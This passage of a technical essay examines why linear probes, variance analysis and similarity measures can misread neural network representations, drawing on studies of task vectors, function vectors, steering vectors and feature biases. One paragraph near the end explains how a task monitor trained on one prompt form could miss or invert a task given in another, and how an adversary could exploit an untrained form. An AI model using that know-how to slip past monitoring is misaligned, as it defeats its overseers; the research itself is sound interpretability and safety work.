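Premise 5 fails outright at the last step of a language model, where a single matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Lee and Kondor's theorem about equal outputs applies there, and its exact form shows how little freedom remains. Let γ(x) be one model's final hidden state for input x, a vector of d numbers. Let Λ be its readout matrix, with one row, called a readout vector, for each output. Write γ\* and Λ\* for the second model. The theorem requires that the vectors γ(x) span all d dimensions and that both readout matrices have rank d, so there must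 be at least d outputs. If

Λ\*γ\*(x) = Λγ(x) for every x,

then there is exactly one invertible matrix A such that

γ\*(x) = A⁻ᵀγ(x) and Λ\* = ΛAᵀ,

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A and A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of that transpose. The same matrix A therefore relates the readout vectors as well as the representations.

The proof starts with d outputs whose readout vectors in the first model are linearly independent. The rank condition guarantees that they exist. Because the hidden states span the space, the corresponding readout vectors in the second model must be independent too. For these d outputs, the equality of scores gives Vγ\*(x) = Uγ(x), where U and V are invertible d-by-d matrices. So γ\*(x) = V⁻¹Uγ(x), with the same matrix for every x. Substituting this into the original equation determines the remaining readout vectors.

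The result extends to two more realistic cases. If the models agree only in their output probabilities, the second model's readout vectors can also differ by a shared shift, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the scores agree only approximately, with a mean squared difference of at most ε², the representations match up to a linear map with a mean squared error of at most ε²/σ₀², where σ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the second readout matrix. For example, when ε is 0.1 and σ₀ is 0.5, the bound is 0.04.

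This theorem rules out a curved g, because the reader would have to apply g⁻¹, which is also curved, and a matrix cannot do that. But the theorem only concerns whether two models share a layout, so the shared layout can still be nonlinear in the task parameters.

For a task vector further upstream, equal outputs still give one equation for every input, F′(r′, x) = F(r, x). But the nonlinear layers in between make these equations nonlinear in r, so inverting a matrix no longer solves them. In the arc example, one network can receive the value a directly and another can recover it from an angle, and both can then pass the same product a·x to the same final layer. Their final hidden states agree, even though the task vectors form a line in the first network and an arc in the second. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may obey "weaker, richer, or only approximate" symmetries, and that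 extending the proof upstream would require finding out how later computation constrains earlier representations.

The same reasoning applies to a task vector r if the reader is linear in r. Suppose the output is r·φ(x), a weighted sum of the coordinates of r with weights that depend on x. For the tasks y = a·x, correct behaviour at x = 1 means that r·φ(1) = a, so φ(1) gives the weights of a perfect linear probe for a. For the polynomials, let c be the list of 15 coefficients and m(x) the corresponding products of variables. Correct behaviour means that r·φ(x) = c·m(x) for every x. Fifteen suitably chosen inputs give 15 equations, whose solution expresses c as a linear function of r. A network with a linear reader must therefore represent the tasks linearly to perform the whole family correctly, but this argument does not apply to Lampinen and McClelland's hypernetwork, which is nonlinear.

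### Changing tasks by adding vectors

Vector arithmetic needs more than a straight layout, because each change of task, such as "add 1" or "multiply by 2", must correspond to a fixed vector. Lampinen and McClelland proved that this cannot work for every transformation of their polynomials, and their proof holds for any layout, straight or curved.

Suppose a network represents each polynomial p as a vector f(p), and that adding the vector u to a polynomial's vector adds 1 to the polynomial, while adding the vector v doubles it. Starting from x, adding 1 and then doubling gives 2(x + 1) = 2x + 2, so f(x) + u + v must represent 2x + 2. Doubling first and then adding 1 gives 2x + 1, so f(x) + v + u must represent 2x + 1. But these sums are the same vector, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The network would have to compute both polynomials from that one vector, even though they differ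 at every x.

The proof holds even if a task has several vectors, as long as adding u or v to any of them gives some vector for the transformed task. The method still fails if we allow a small approximation error, because the two polynomials differ by 1 everywhere, so at any x the network must be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them. For "add 3" and "multiply by 3", which were both among the trained transformations, the results are 3x + 9 and 3x + 3, so the error on one of them is at least 3.

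Some smaller sets of transformations do fit a linear layout. Adding constants is commutative, which is consistent with the straight line that the small transformers learned for "add k". Multiplying by positive constants is commutative too, and if a network represented a positive number by its logarithm, multiplying by 2 would mean adding log 2. But adding 1 would then no longer be a fixed step, and no layout can turn both operations into vector addition at once.

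This rules out one linear tool, the vector difference, but not linear layouts. The reason comes from the same proof in Lampinen and McClelland's supplement. If the representation is the list of coefficients c itself, affine maps can replace the fixed vectors. An affine map multiplies c by a matrix and then adds a vector. Adding a constant changes one coordinate, multiplying by a constant scales every coordinate, and permuting the variables reorders the coordinates. Affine maps need not commute, so the contradiction disappears. For example, if e is the vector with a 1 in the place of the constant term and 0 everywhere else, adding 1 and then doubling gives 2c + 2e, while doubling and then adding 1 gives 2c + e.

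Squaring is harder because the coefficients of p² are sums of products of the coefficients of p. For example, (b + ax)² = b² + 2abx + a²x², and no affine map of (b, a) produces these coefficients. Lampinen and McClelland therefore add the product of every pair of coefficients to the representation, so that each coefficient of the square is a weighted sum of these products. This makes the other transformations only slightly more complicated. For example, when b becomes b + 1, ab becomes ab + a, which is still an affine function of the representation.

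The whole list has at most 190 numbers, so it fits easily into the network's 512 dimensions. There are 120 pairwise products of the 15 coefficients, and the squares have degree 4, so a polynomial in four variables needs up to 70 more coefficients. This construction can't square the result again, because that would require products of four of the original coefficients, which the list does not contain.

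A linear probe could have decoded the coefficient layout perfectly, and that layout would have supported every transformation in the experiment, but correct behaviour did not require it. An invertible map g can turn the coefficient layout into a different one. If M is the affine map that performs a transformation on the coefficient layout, then g∘M∘g⁻¹ performs the same transformation on the new layout. When g is curved, g∘M∘g⁻¹ is generally not affine, but a task network with nonlinear layers can approximate it.

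### Computing on encrypted representations

Cryptography provides an extreme example of a system whose internal states look unlike what it computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted value, which decrypts to the result that the ordinary calculation would have reached at the same step.

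A toy version of the RSA cipher lets a computer multiply whole numbers correctly without holding them in readable form. It encrypts each number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these two codes and taking the remainder again gives 17, which is the code for 8, the product of 2 and 4. The codes for 1 to 8 are 1, 8, 27, 31, 26, 18, 13 and 17, and a straight line fitted to them recovers the original numbers with an R² of only 0.09. Fully homomorphic schemes are much more secure and can also add, so they can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

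A system can compute systematically and handle new inputs even if a linear probe would not recover the quantities involved at any step. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on attempts to decide from representations alone whether a system's computations are compositional, meaning that they build complex results from reusable parts. An encrypted calculation, for example, is compositional, but recovering its parts requires the right nonlinear decoder.

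Allowing every possible decoder does not solve the problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed this for *causal abstraction*, a method of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher applies an invertible map to a hidden state, replaces the coordinates that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables with those from another run, and maps the result back. The swap succeeds if the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Most studies use a linear map. Sutter and colleagues agree that there is no a priori reason to expect networks to encode information linearly, but they prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

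Their experiments support this. One task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, for instance that "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With flexible maps, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of swaps, although they could not do the task. Maps flexible enough to find a nonlinear layout can therefore also find one that the network doesn't have. Polynomial probes, which allow limited curvature, are one compromise.

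Encryption has clear limits as a guide to trained networks. Cryptographers design these schemes to give similar values unrelated codes. Gradient descent adjusts weights in small steps, and it is hard to see why it would arrive at such a scheme when a smoother code lowers the error just as well. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such practical constraints may push both brains and artificial networks towards simpler representations. Consistent with this, Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match in the Pythia language models became less complex as training went on.

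Separately trained systems also often learn similar representations, which would be surprising if every layout were equally likely. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that efficiency, task demands or learning dynamics lead different systems to the same solutions. The other is that the systems share only their easiest features, which dominate the comparison, while the rest of what they compute may be laid out incompatibly.

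## When one task has several representations

A network may represent one task with several different vectors, as Lampinen and McClelland warned, just as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 define the same function. The average of a task's vectors may then not perform the task at all, and a linear probe can fail even though every vector specifies its task exactly.

### Equivalent representations

Two vectors r and r′ are *equivalent* if F(r, x) = F(r′, x) for every input x. The equivalent representations of a task T form the set

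{r : F(r, x) = T(x) for every x}.

If this set contains more than one vector for some task, the map from representations to tasks is *many-to-one*. The definition depends on the reader F, so two vectors can be equivalent in one network but not in another. For trained networks, the outputs only need to agree up to a small error.

In the simplest case, equivalent vectors differ only in a direction that the reader ignores. If r has two coordinates and the reader uses only the first, then (3, 0) and (3, 7) specify the same task. Language models seem to have many such directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) examined steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for five traits in two models. Many geometrically distinct vectors had the same effect, and perpendicular perturbations, other extraction methods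 and varied prompts all failed to single one out. The vectors steered reliably, but researchers could not tell from their effects which direction represents the trait. The ignored directions do not harm a linear probe, because it can give them zero weight.

Hypernetworks can have equivalent vectors that differ in ways the reader does use. If we swap two hidden units in the same layer of the task network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the output stays the same. Two vectors r and r′ that produce the original and swapped weights are therefore equivalent, although the task network uses every weight. A layer of n units allows n! orderings, but a trained hypernetwork may be unable to produce more than one of them, especially if, like Lampinen and McClelland's, it only adds corrections to default weights that all tasks share.

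A many-to-one map, in which several vectors correspond to a single behaviour, is easily confused with two other arrangements. In the first, the arc of multiplication tasks, each task has exactly one vector, and the linear probe loses accuracy only because the vectors lie along a curve. In the second, one vector represents several tasks at once. For example, a language model whose prompt mixes antonyms with French translations may divide its probability between the two answers, and a linear probe might recover both tasks from the same r.

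### The cost to a linear probe

Suppose a linear probe ĉ = Wr + b recovers the task parameters exactly from every representation. If r and r′ are equivalent, they have the same parameters, so

Wr + b = Wr′ + b, and therefore W(r − r′) = 0.

Every row of W must be orthogonal to every difference between equivalent vectors. Let D be the span of these differences. If D is the whole space in which r lies, W must be zero. The probe then predicts the constant b for every task and is exact only if all tasks have the same parameters.

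If D is smaller, a probe may still work. When r has d dimensions and D has k, W can use only the other d − k, and it needs at least m of them to recover m parameters that vary independently. In the example with the ignored coordinate, d is 2 and k is 1, which leaves one dimension for one parameter. The argument applies only to vectors that the encoder produces, so if the encoder always gives a task the same vector, the probe faces no constraint, even if the reader would accept many equivalents.

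Differences between equivalent vectors can rule out a linear probe only if the reader is nonlinear. If the reader is linear, with output r·φ(x), then two equivalent vectors r and r′ satisfy (r − r′)·φ(x) = 0 for every x, so they differ only in directions that don't affect the output.

A similar argument applies to probes that are only approximately right. Because the probe is a linear map plus a constant, its average prediction over several vectors equals its prediction for their average. Suppose two tasks have parameters c and c′, and their representations have the same average. The probe's average prediction is then the same for both tasks, so it is wrong by at least |c − c′|/2 for at least one of them.

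### Four vectors for two tasks

Let the reader compute

F(r, x) = r₁r₂x.

In a very small hypernetwork, the task representation r = (r₁, r₂) supplies the two weights of a task network with one hidden unit. The tasks are y = a·x, with a = r₁r₂. Reversing the signs of both weights leaves their product unchanged, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both represent a = 1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both represent a = −1.

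The difference between the two vectors for a = 1 is (2, 2), and the difference for a = −1 is (2, −2). These span the plane, so no linear probe can be exact. If the four vectors are equally common, the average of a·r₁ is

(1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0,

and the average of a·r₂ is also 0. The averages of a, r₁ and r₂ are all zero too, so neither coordinate has any correlation with a. Least squares gives both a weight of zero, and R² is 0. (A linear classifier could separate one corner from the rest and get three of the four right.) A degree-2 probe, which can use the product r₁r₂, would recover a exactly.

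Averaging the vectors for each task also fails. Each average is (0, 0), which makes the reader multiply by 0. The difference between the averages is also (0, 0), so adding any multiple of it changes nothing. Using the difference between two individual vectors is also unreliable. For example, adding (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2) to (1, −1) changes a from −1 to 1 as intended, but adding it to the equivalent vector (−1, 1) gives (−1, 3), which changes a from −1 to −3.

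Distances are just as misleading. Equivalent vectors are about 2.83 apart, but each vector is only 2 away from both vectors for the other task, so its nearest neighbours always belong to the other task. K-means, which groups points around cluster centres, would form two clusters that each contain one vector from each task. Representational similarity analysis would give a correlation of −1, the lowest possible, because the pairs that perform the same task are the furthest apart.

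The probe score depends on how often the encoder uses each vector. Suppose it uses (1, 1) and (1, −1) for a share p of prompts and the other two vectors for the rest, with both tasks equally common. Then a is uncorrelated with r₁ and has a correlation of 2p − 1 with r₂, so

R² = (2p − 1)².

R² is 1 when p is 100%, 0.64 at 90%, 0.25 at 75% and 0 at 50%, although the network performs the task perfectly in every case. If a researcher sampled only prompts that produce (1, 1) and (1, −1), the probe â = r₂ would have an R² of 1, but it would give the wrong sign on all other prompts.

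Equivalent vectors also make it harder to assess a transformation such as a meta-mapping. Suppose the transformation should output "multiply by 1", for which the encoder's own vector is (1, 1). The output (−1, −1) performs the task perfectly despite its squared distance of 8 from this target, while (1, 0.5), at a squared distance of only 0.25, makes every answer half as large as it should be. Lampinen and McClelland make the same point with the equivalent expressions 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2, and warn that a transformed vector that misses its nominal target need not be wrong. They trained the meta-mappings on squared distance, which penalises such harmless misses, but their zero-shot scores avoid this problem because they compare the polynomials' values.

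### Alternative ways to compute exclusive-or

The clearest evidence that networks can compute the same function using different internal representations comes from work on features of inputs rather than tasks. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary inputs X and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) compares two networks that compute XOR with two hidden units each. One network has an OR unit and an AND unit, and subtracts the AND unit's output from the OR unit's. The other has a unit for "X but not Y" and a unit for "Y but not X", and adds their outputs.

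| X, Y | XOR | Hidden units: OR, AND | Hidden units: X but not Y, Y but not X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The OR and AND units respond identically to (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the other pair responds identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Lampinen and colleagues explain in *Representation biases* that each code discards information the other keeps, so not even a nonlinear map can fully convert one into the other. By contrast, the natural codes for a linear feature are all linear transformations of one another. Hermann and Lampinen also found that the distances between the inputs' representations in one network correlate negatively with those in the other, even though the networks compute the same function. The correlation is about −0.79 for straight-line distance.

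These codes show that separate networks, or separate parts of a wide network, can reach the same answer through different intermediate features. They are not strictly equivalent representations, because each needs its own decoder. Hermann and Lampinen expect a large hidden layer to contain units that partly represent both solutions, while still favouring one.

A regression that looks only for the final XOR value can miss representations of its components, such as AND and OR. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) examined networks that had learned an easy and a hard feature of the same 32 binary inputs. The easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The researchers asked whether the networks might strongly represent such components of the hard feature without strongly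 representing its final value.

To allow for this, they gave each pattern of the relevant inputs its own label and used regression to predict the representations from these labels. A feature that depends on four binary inputs has 16 patterns, and the regression predicts the average representation for each. Any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of the 16 labels. For example, with the two inputs of XOR, AND is the label for (1, 1), and OR is the sum of the labels for (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The regression therefore captures every way of computing the hard feature, as long as the network doesn't mix in irrelevant inputs.

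When the networks learned both features at once, a large gap between the easy and hard features remained even when Lampinen and colleagues counted all the hard feature's input patterns. When they trained the hard feature first and used the same measure, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more than the easy one. With ordinary regression, training the hard feature first had narrowed the gap only somewhat. They concluded that the gap comes from both learning order and the greater number of ways to represent a hard feature.

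The input-pattern regression may also overstate how much of the representation serves the hard feature, because it counts any leftover information about the relevant inputs. Hermann and Lampinen found that this leftover information can be substantial. In their networks, a linear decoder could recover a single input's value with about 80% accuracy even when the input belonged to a feature that did not help predict the label.

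The same approach could work for tasks, with a separate label for each combination of task and prompt form. In the four-vector example, task labels explain none of the variance in r, but separate labels for the four vectors explain all of it. However, the researcher has to know which prompt forms to label, while for binary inputs all the possible patterns are known in advance.

### Function vectors from examples and from instructions

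Language models allow a more direct test, because a user can specify a task either by examples or by an instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues compared the two in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), using about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. The models performed about equally well either way. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, averaged 85% both with ten examples and with good instructions.

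Davidson and colleagues extended Todd and colleagues' method for extracting function vectors to instructions. The original method tests attention heads on prompts with shuffled answers. Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so they were replaced with one of three kinds of uninformative text: random tokens of similar probability, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. Davidson and colleagues then selected the 20 heads with the largest effects and summed their average outputs on informative instructions. In the best models, adding this vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither examples nor instructions.

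The two forms shared 7 of their top 20 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and only 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The overlap is small but well above chance. Two random sets of 20 would share 0.6 heads on average in the 3B models, which have 672 attention heads, and 0.4 in the 8B models, which have 1,024. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two forms use partly overlapping mechanisms and do not produce a common task representation, at least as function vectors measure it.

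However, the choice of heads is evidence about the encoder and does not settle how many task representations there are, since different heads could add up to the same function vector. Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using heads selected with one form of the task (instructions or examples) and activations from the other. These worked less well than the ordinary function vectors in every case. Performance usually dropped less when they combined instruction heads with example activations than when they combined example heads with instruction activations, so the heads that matter most for examples seem to carry less of the task when it comes from an instruction.

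The function vectors extracted from examples and from instructions are not strictly equivalent. Both kinds worked less well outside the setting in which Davidson and colleagues had extracted them, and instruction vectors lost more effectiveness. For instance, instruction vectors performed poorly in prompts with shuffled examples. This may be partly because they are weaker. In the four main models, the top 20 heads for examples had an average effect two to five times as large as the top 20 for instructions. Two vectors could therefore point towards the same task but differ in how well they overcome a misleading prompt.

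Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they contain complementary information. But Davidson and colleagues also tried adding the same vector twice, and for some models and settings this worked about as well. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the intervention being stronger. Doubling matched the combination less often when they tested the vectors outside their original settings or chose the best layer for each intervention, so added strength probably does not explain the whole benefit.

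The study is good evidence that a model reaches similar behaviour through different internal routes, but weaker evidence that one task has two equivalent vectors. The routes might converge on a common representation that function vectors do not capture. In the heads that the two forms share, the two forms' activations were more similar in later layers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot conclusively prove the negative".

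### Formats, languages and images

In a follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the same concept, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors within one question type had a mean similarity of 0.90, even though they included different concepts. As in the four-vector example, a vector's closest neighbours could belong to a different concept.

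These vectors also have different effects. Opiełka and colleagues gave the model a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the word "salty". The antonym vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. If a task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, giving an English antonym, giving a French antonym and choosing a lettered option are three different tasks, so the result shows that one concept has several task vectors. Davidson and colleagues come closer to testing several representations of one task, because both their prompt forms end with the same question and have the same answer.

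Opiełka and colleagues found a more stable signal in other attention heads. They selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept across all three formats, and summed those outputs to form *concept vectors*. In the same example, these vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, depending on the format they came from. At most one of the ten heads that best encoded the concept was also among the ten that most affected the answer. A model can therefore have one representation that stays constant across formats and another that varies with format and affects behaviour more strongly.

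There is also evidence for a common task representation. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) used text examples, image examples or instructions to specify tasks to models that process both images and text. At an intermediate layer, the task vectors clustered by task, while the embeddings of the images and texts did not. The models could also apply a task specified by text examples to an image. Vectors for the same task may still differ slightly by form within a cluster, but the clustering shows that a change of form need not separate them as widely as it did in the results of Opiełka and colleagues.

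Some representations barely depend on format. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception, by subtracting a model's average activations on stories about one concept from its average activations on stories about the other. In the language model Qwen3-8B, vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 across five prompt formats. This is a milder test, because every format contained the same story and the researchers averaged only over the story's words. The subtraction also removes anything a format adds equally to both sets of activations.

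This last point helps explain when different forms would defeat a linear probe. Suppose each prompt form adds its own fixed vector to r, whatever the task. With five forms, the differences between equivalent vectors span at most four dimensions, so a probe in a model with thousands of dimensions still has many directions it can use. A probe is more likely to fail when the effect of form depends on the task, as in the four-vector example, where switching to the other vector means adding (−2, −2) for one task and (−2, 2) for the other. Even then, 50 tasks in two forms, with one average vector for each combination, give at most 50 independent differences. The language-model experiments are therefore far from satisfying the condition that leaves only the zero probe. They give more reason to worry that a probe fitted to one form will fail on another.

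### When an encoder settles on one representation

A network may use only some of the equivalent vectors that its reader would accept. For the polynomials, any set of 50 examples can change gradually into any other set from the same polynomial. If the encoder is continuous, r also changes gradually, and if the network always performs the task correctly, r stays in the set of equivalent vectors. In the r₁r₂ example, the vectors for a = 1 form a hyperbola with two branches, one through (1, 1) and one through (−1, −1). A continuous encoder must stay on one branch, because any path to the other passes through vectors for different tasks.

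The encoder could still move along a branch, for instance from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). Averaging these two points gives (1.5, 0.75), which multiplies by 1.125 instead of 1. This error is much smaller than the one caused by averaging across branches.

The success of Lampinen and McClelland's meta-mappings suggests that their encoder was fairly consistent. Training a meta-mapping on squared distance pushes its output towards the average of its targets. If the target for one polynomial had alternated between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the meta-mapping would have learned to output (0, 0), which does not perform the task. The zero-shot score of 89% would be hard to explain if this had happened often. For the video games, they also stored a vector for each task and updated it slowly with each new set of examples, which would work badly if successive sets produced equivalent but distant vectors.

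Nothing similar guarantees that examples and instructions will share a vector in a language model. Ten pairs of countries and capitals can't be gradually changed into the sentence "Map a country to its capital city", and training to predict the next word rewards the right answer whether or not the two prompts produce the same r. Models may also learn to use examples and instructions at different stages. Davidson and colleagues found that further training left the heads for examples largely unchanged, and suggest that it adds another mechanism for inferring tasks. In the OLMo-2 models, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised training on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses.

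More models may be able to use a task vector than to produce an effective one from an instruction. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from models with this further training and added them to the corresponding base models. Accuracy rose substantially in three base models, but the Llama-3.2 models gained little or became slightly worse. Where accuracy rose, the base model could already use a task vector that it was less able to produce itself.

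This dependence on prompt form makes it harder to monitor which task a model has inferred. Davidson and colleagues warn that task representations may be hard to identify in prompts that combine several forms, use role descriptions or explanations, or disguise the task. A monitor trained only on prompts with examples could miss the same task when it is given as an instruction, and in the worst case it could reliably report the opposite, as the probe â = r₂ does. Training the monitor on several forms would help with those forms, but an adversary can look for one that was left out. Concept vectors might provide a signal that varies less across forms, but Opiełka and colleagues found that these vectors have almost no effect when the prompt does not already contain the concept. A monitor that relied on them would therefore be tracking something other than the vector that causes the model to perform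 the task.

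## What variance and probe accuracy measure

The last premise of a linear analysis is that probe scores and variance show what a network uses. Researchers who rely on it may dismiss a property because it accounts for little of the variance, an inference to which small networks with known tasks provide counterexamples. They may also conclude from a high probe score that the network organises its representations around the property, but untrained networks provide counterexamples to this.

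### Two regressions in opposite directions

A probe predicts a property from the representation. The *variance explained* by a property comes from the opposite regression, and is the share of the variation in the representations that the property's value predicts. Let φ be the representation of an input, with the mean over all inputs subtracted, and let f be the property's value, centred in the same way. Least squares finds the W that minimises the average of ‖φ − Wf‖², and the variance explained is

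1 − E‖φ − Wf‖² / E‖φ‖².

In the earlier example, with vectors (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1), the first coordinate accounts for 99% of the variance. If the first coordinate encodes property A and the second encodes property B, a linear probe can recover both perfectly, using a weight of 1/10 for A and 1 for B, and so can any later layer of the network. Multiplying a coordinate by s multiplies its variance by s², but a probe or later layer can divide its weight on that coordinate by s and get the same answer. The scale of a coordinate therefore affects a probe's accuracy only if the representation is noisy or the probe is trained with a penalty on large weights.

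### An easy and a hard feature

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether training produces such unequal scales. They studied input features rather than tasks, which let them make the features equally important. Each feature had its own output, and the features were statistically independent, so the network could not use one to predict the other.

*Representation biases*, by Lampinen and colleagues, describes a network with four hidden layers that learned to report two features of lists of binary numbers. The easy feature was the value of one number. The hard feature was the sum of four others modulo 2, which is 1 when an odd number of the four are 1. The remaining numbers were noise. The network reported both features perfectly on held-out inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

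Each feature was 1 for half of the inputs, so the variance it explains is proportional to the squared distance between the average representation of inputs where it is 1 and the average where it is 0. A tenfold difference in variance means that this distance was about three times as large for the easy feature, but the smaller distance was still enough for perfect accuracy.

A direction can also have high variance without affecting the outputs. The last hidden layer has 64 units, and the two outputs are weighted sums of them, so only two directions in that 64-dimensional space can affect the answers. Variation along the other 62 has no effect on behaviour, however large it is.

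The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance explained by that feature kept growing long afterwards, fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. The individual units that eventually carried the most information about the hard feature had carried the most about the easy feature early on, and their signal for the easy feature also grew as they acquired the hard one. A feature's final share of the variance therefore depends partly on what else the network learned.

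### Effects on principal components and similarity analysis

When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of this layer, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature was not visible in the plot because it appeared only in the third component. Training on more easy features moved it to later components, and with four, it appeared in the sixth. In a network that computes hundreds of features, a hard one could easily be missing from every component a researcher looks at.

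The same problem affects attempts to simplify a network. With only the first two components of its representations, one network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. t-SNE, a nonlinear plotting method that tries to keep near neighbours together, showed the hard feature more clearly when there was one easy feature, but its plots also became difficult to read when there were four.

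Representational similarity analysis can also hide the hard feature. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to output both an easy and a hard feature, and found that its representations closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy feature alone.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the two-feature network represents only the two features, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. If inputs that differ only in the hard feature are a distance of 1 apart, then those that differ only in the easy feature are √10 apart, those that differ in both are √11 apart, and those that differ in neither are 0 apart. In a network that represents only one of the features, the distance is 1 if the inputs differ in that feature and 0 otherwise. If all four kinds of pair are equally common, the two-feature network's distances have a correlation of 0.97 with those of the easy-only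 network and 0.20 with those of the hard-only network, even though the two-feature network performs both tasks equally well.

Comparisons between trained networks can be even more misleading. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on several hard features could look more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard features. One reason is that a network can compute a hard feature, such as exclusive-or, in several ways. Replacing straight-line distance with cosine distance did not remove the bias.

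Hermann and Lampinen found something similar with images. Two networks trained to classify texture, the hardest of three visual features, had a similarity of 0.41, while two networks with random weights had 0.62. Low similarity between two networks is therefore poor evidence that they compute different things.

### Causes of the bias and exceptions to it

As the regression on input patterns indicated, the bias comes partly from the order in which a network learns features and partly from their complexity, since a network can represent a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. In the learning curves, the hard feature explained more of the variance after a network had trained on it alone, but the easy feature overtook it soon after training on both began.

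How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues compared features present in 50% of the inputs with equally difficult ones present in 10%. The rare features explained less variance, although the network output all of them with perfect accuracy. Part of this difference follows from the formula for variance. If a feature is present in a share p of the inputs and shifts the representation by a fixed distance, it contributes variance proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones, so a rare feature explains only 36% as much variance as a common one that causes an equally large shift.

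In transformers that predicted several features one after another, the features predicted earlier generally explained more variance near the output. Features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject of a sentence, also explained more than features with two, such as whether that noun was singular or plural. Neither being predicted earlier nor having more possible values makes a feature more important to the network's task.

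The bias sometimes favours a more complex feature over a simpler one. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify the colour, texture and shape of a single object. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance, as expected, since a single pixel can reveal it. In ResNets, which have residual connections, shape explained the most, even though the networks learned it last. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced every feature to two categories, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in the ResNets.

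Training settings can also reverse the bias. When the researchers combined the optimiser Adam with moderate rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature gained a slight advantage, but only once training had fully converged. Earlier on, the easy feature dominated even though the network already handled the hard one well. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature kept its advantage throughout, and transformers trained on sequences showed fairly consistent biases at every dropout rate. A researcher therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that simple features always take up a fixed amount of extra variance.

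These results make two of the suggested explanations for Lampinen and McClelland's plot more plausible. The constant polynomials, which lay on the outside of the plot, are the simplest tasks in the family and also a common kind. If the bias extends from input features to whole tasks, we would expect these polynomials to stand out in the leading components whether or not the network treats them as special. However, the experiments did not involve task representations, and the bias has many exceptions, so it may not carry over.

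### What an untrained network already provides

A high probe score on held-out tasks shows that a representation is linearly organised, but not that training produced this organisation. Alain and Bengio found that random layers could improve a probe's accuracy on handwritten digits, and later work shows how much an untrained network can contribute to probe accuracy.

Hermann and Lampinen trained linear probes on two untrained image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. The probes identified an object's colour perfectly, and its shape and texture with accuracy well above chance. In a second set of images, each showing a large letter made of copies of a smaller one, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified either letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance.

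Training often made features less decodable when the network did not need them. For example, after networks were trained to classify shape, probes recovered colour and texture less accurately than they had from the untrained networks, though still above chance. An above-chance score for a feature may therefore reflect information that was already decodable with the random starting weights.

The untrained scores also helped to predict what a network would learn. When colour and shape both identified the correct label, a trained network represented colour more strongly, and colour was also easier to decode before training. In another experiment, the networks received binary inputs with an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time and a hard one that matched it 90% of the time, and they relied more on the easy one. In related runs, a probe could recover the easy feature with about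 75% accuracy before training, but could recover the hard one only at chance. Simple features can therefore start with an advantage that training amplifies.

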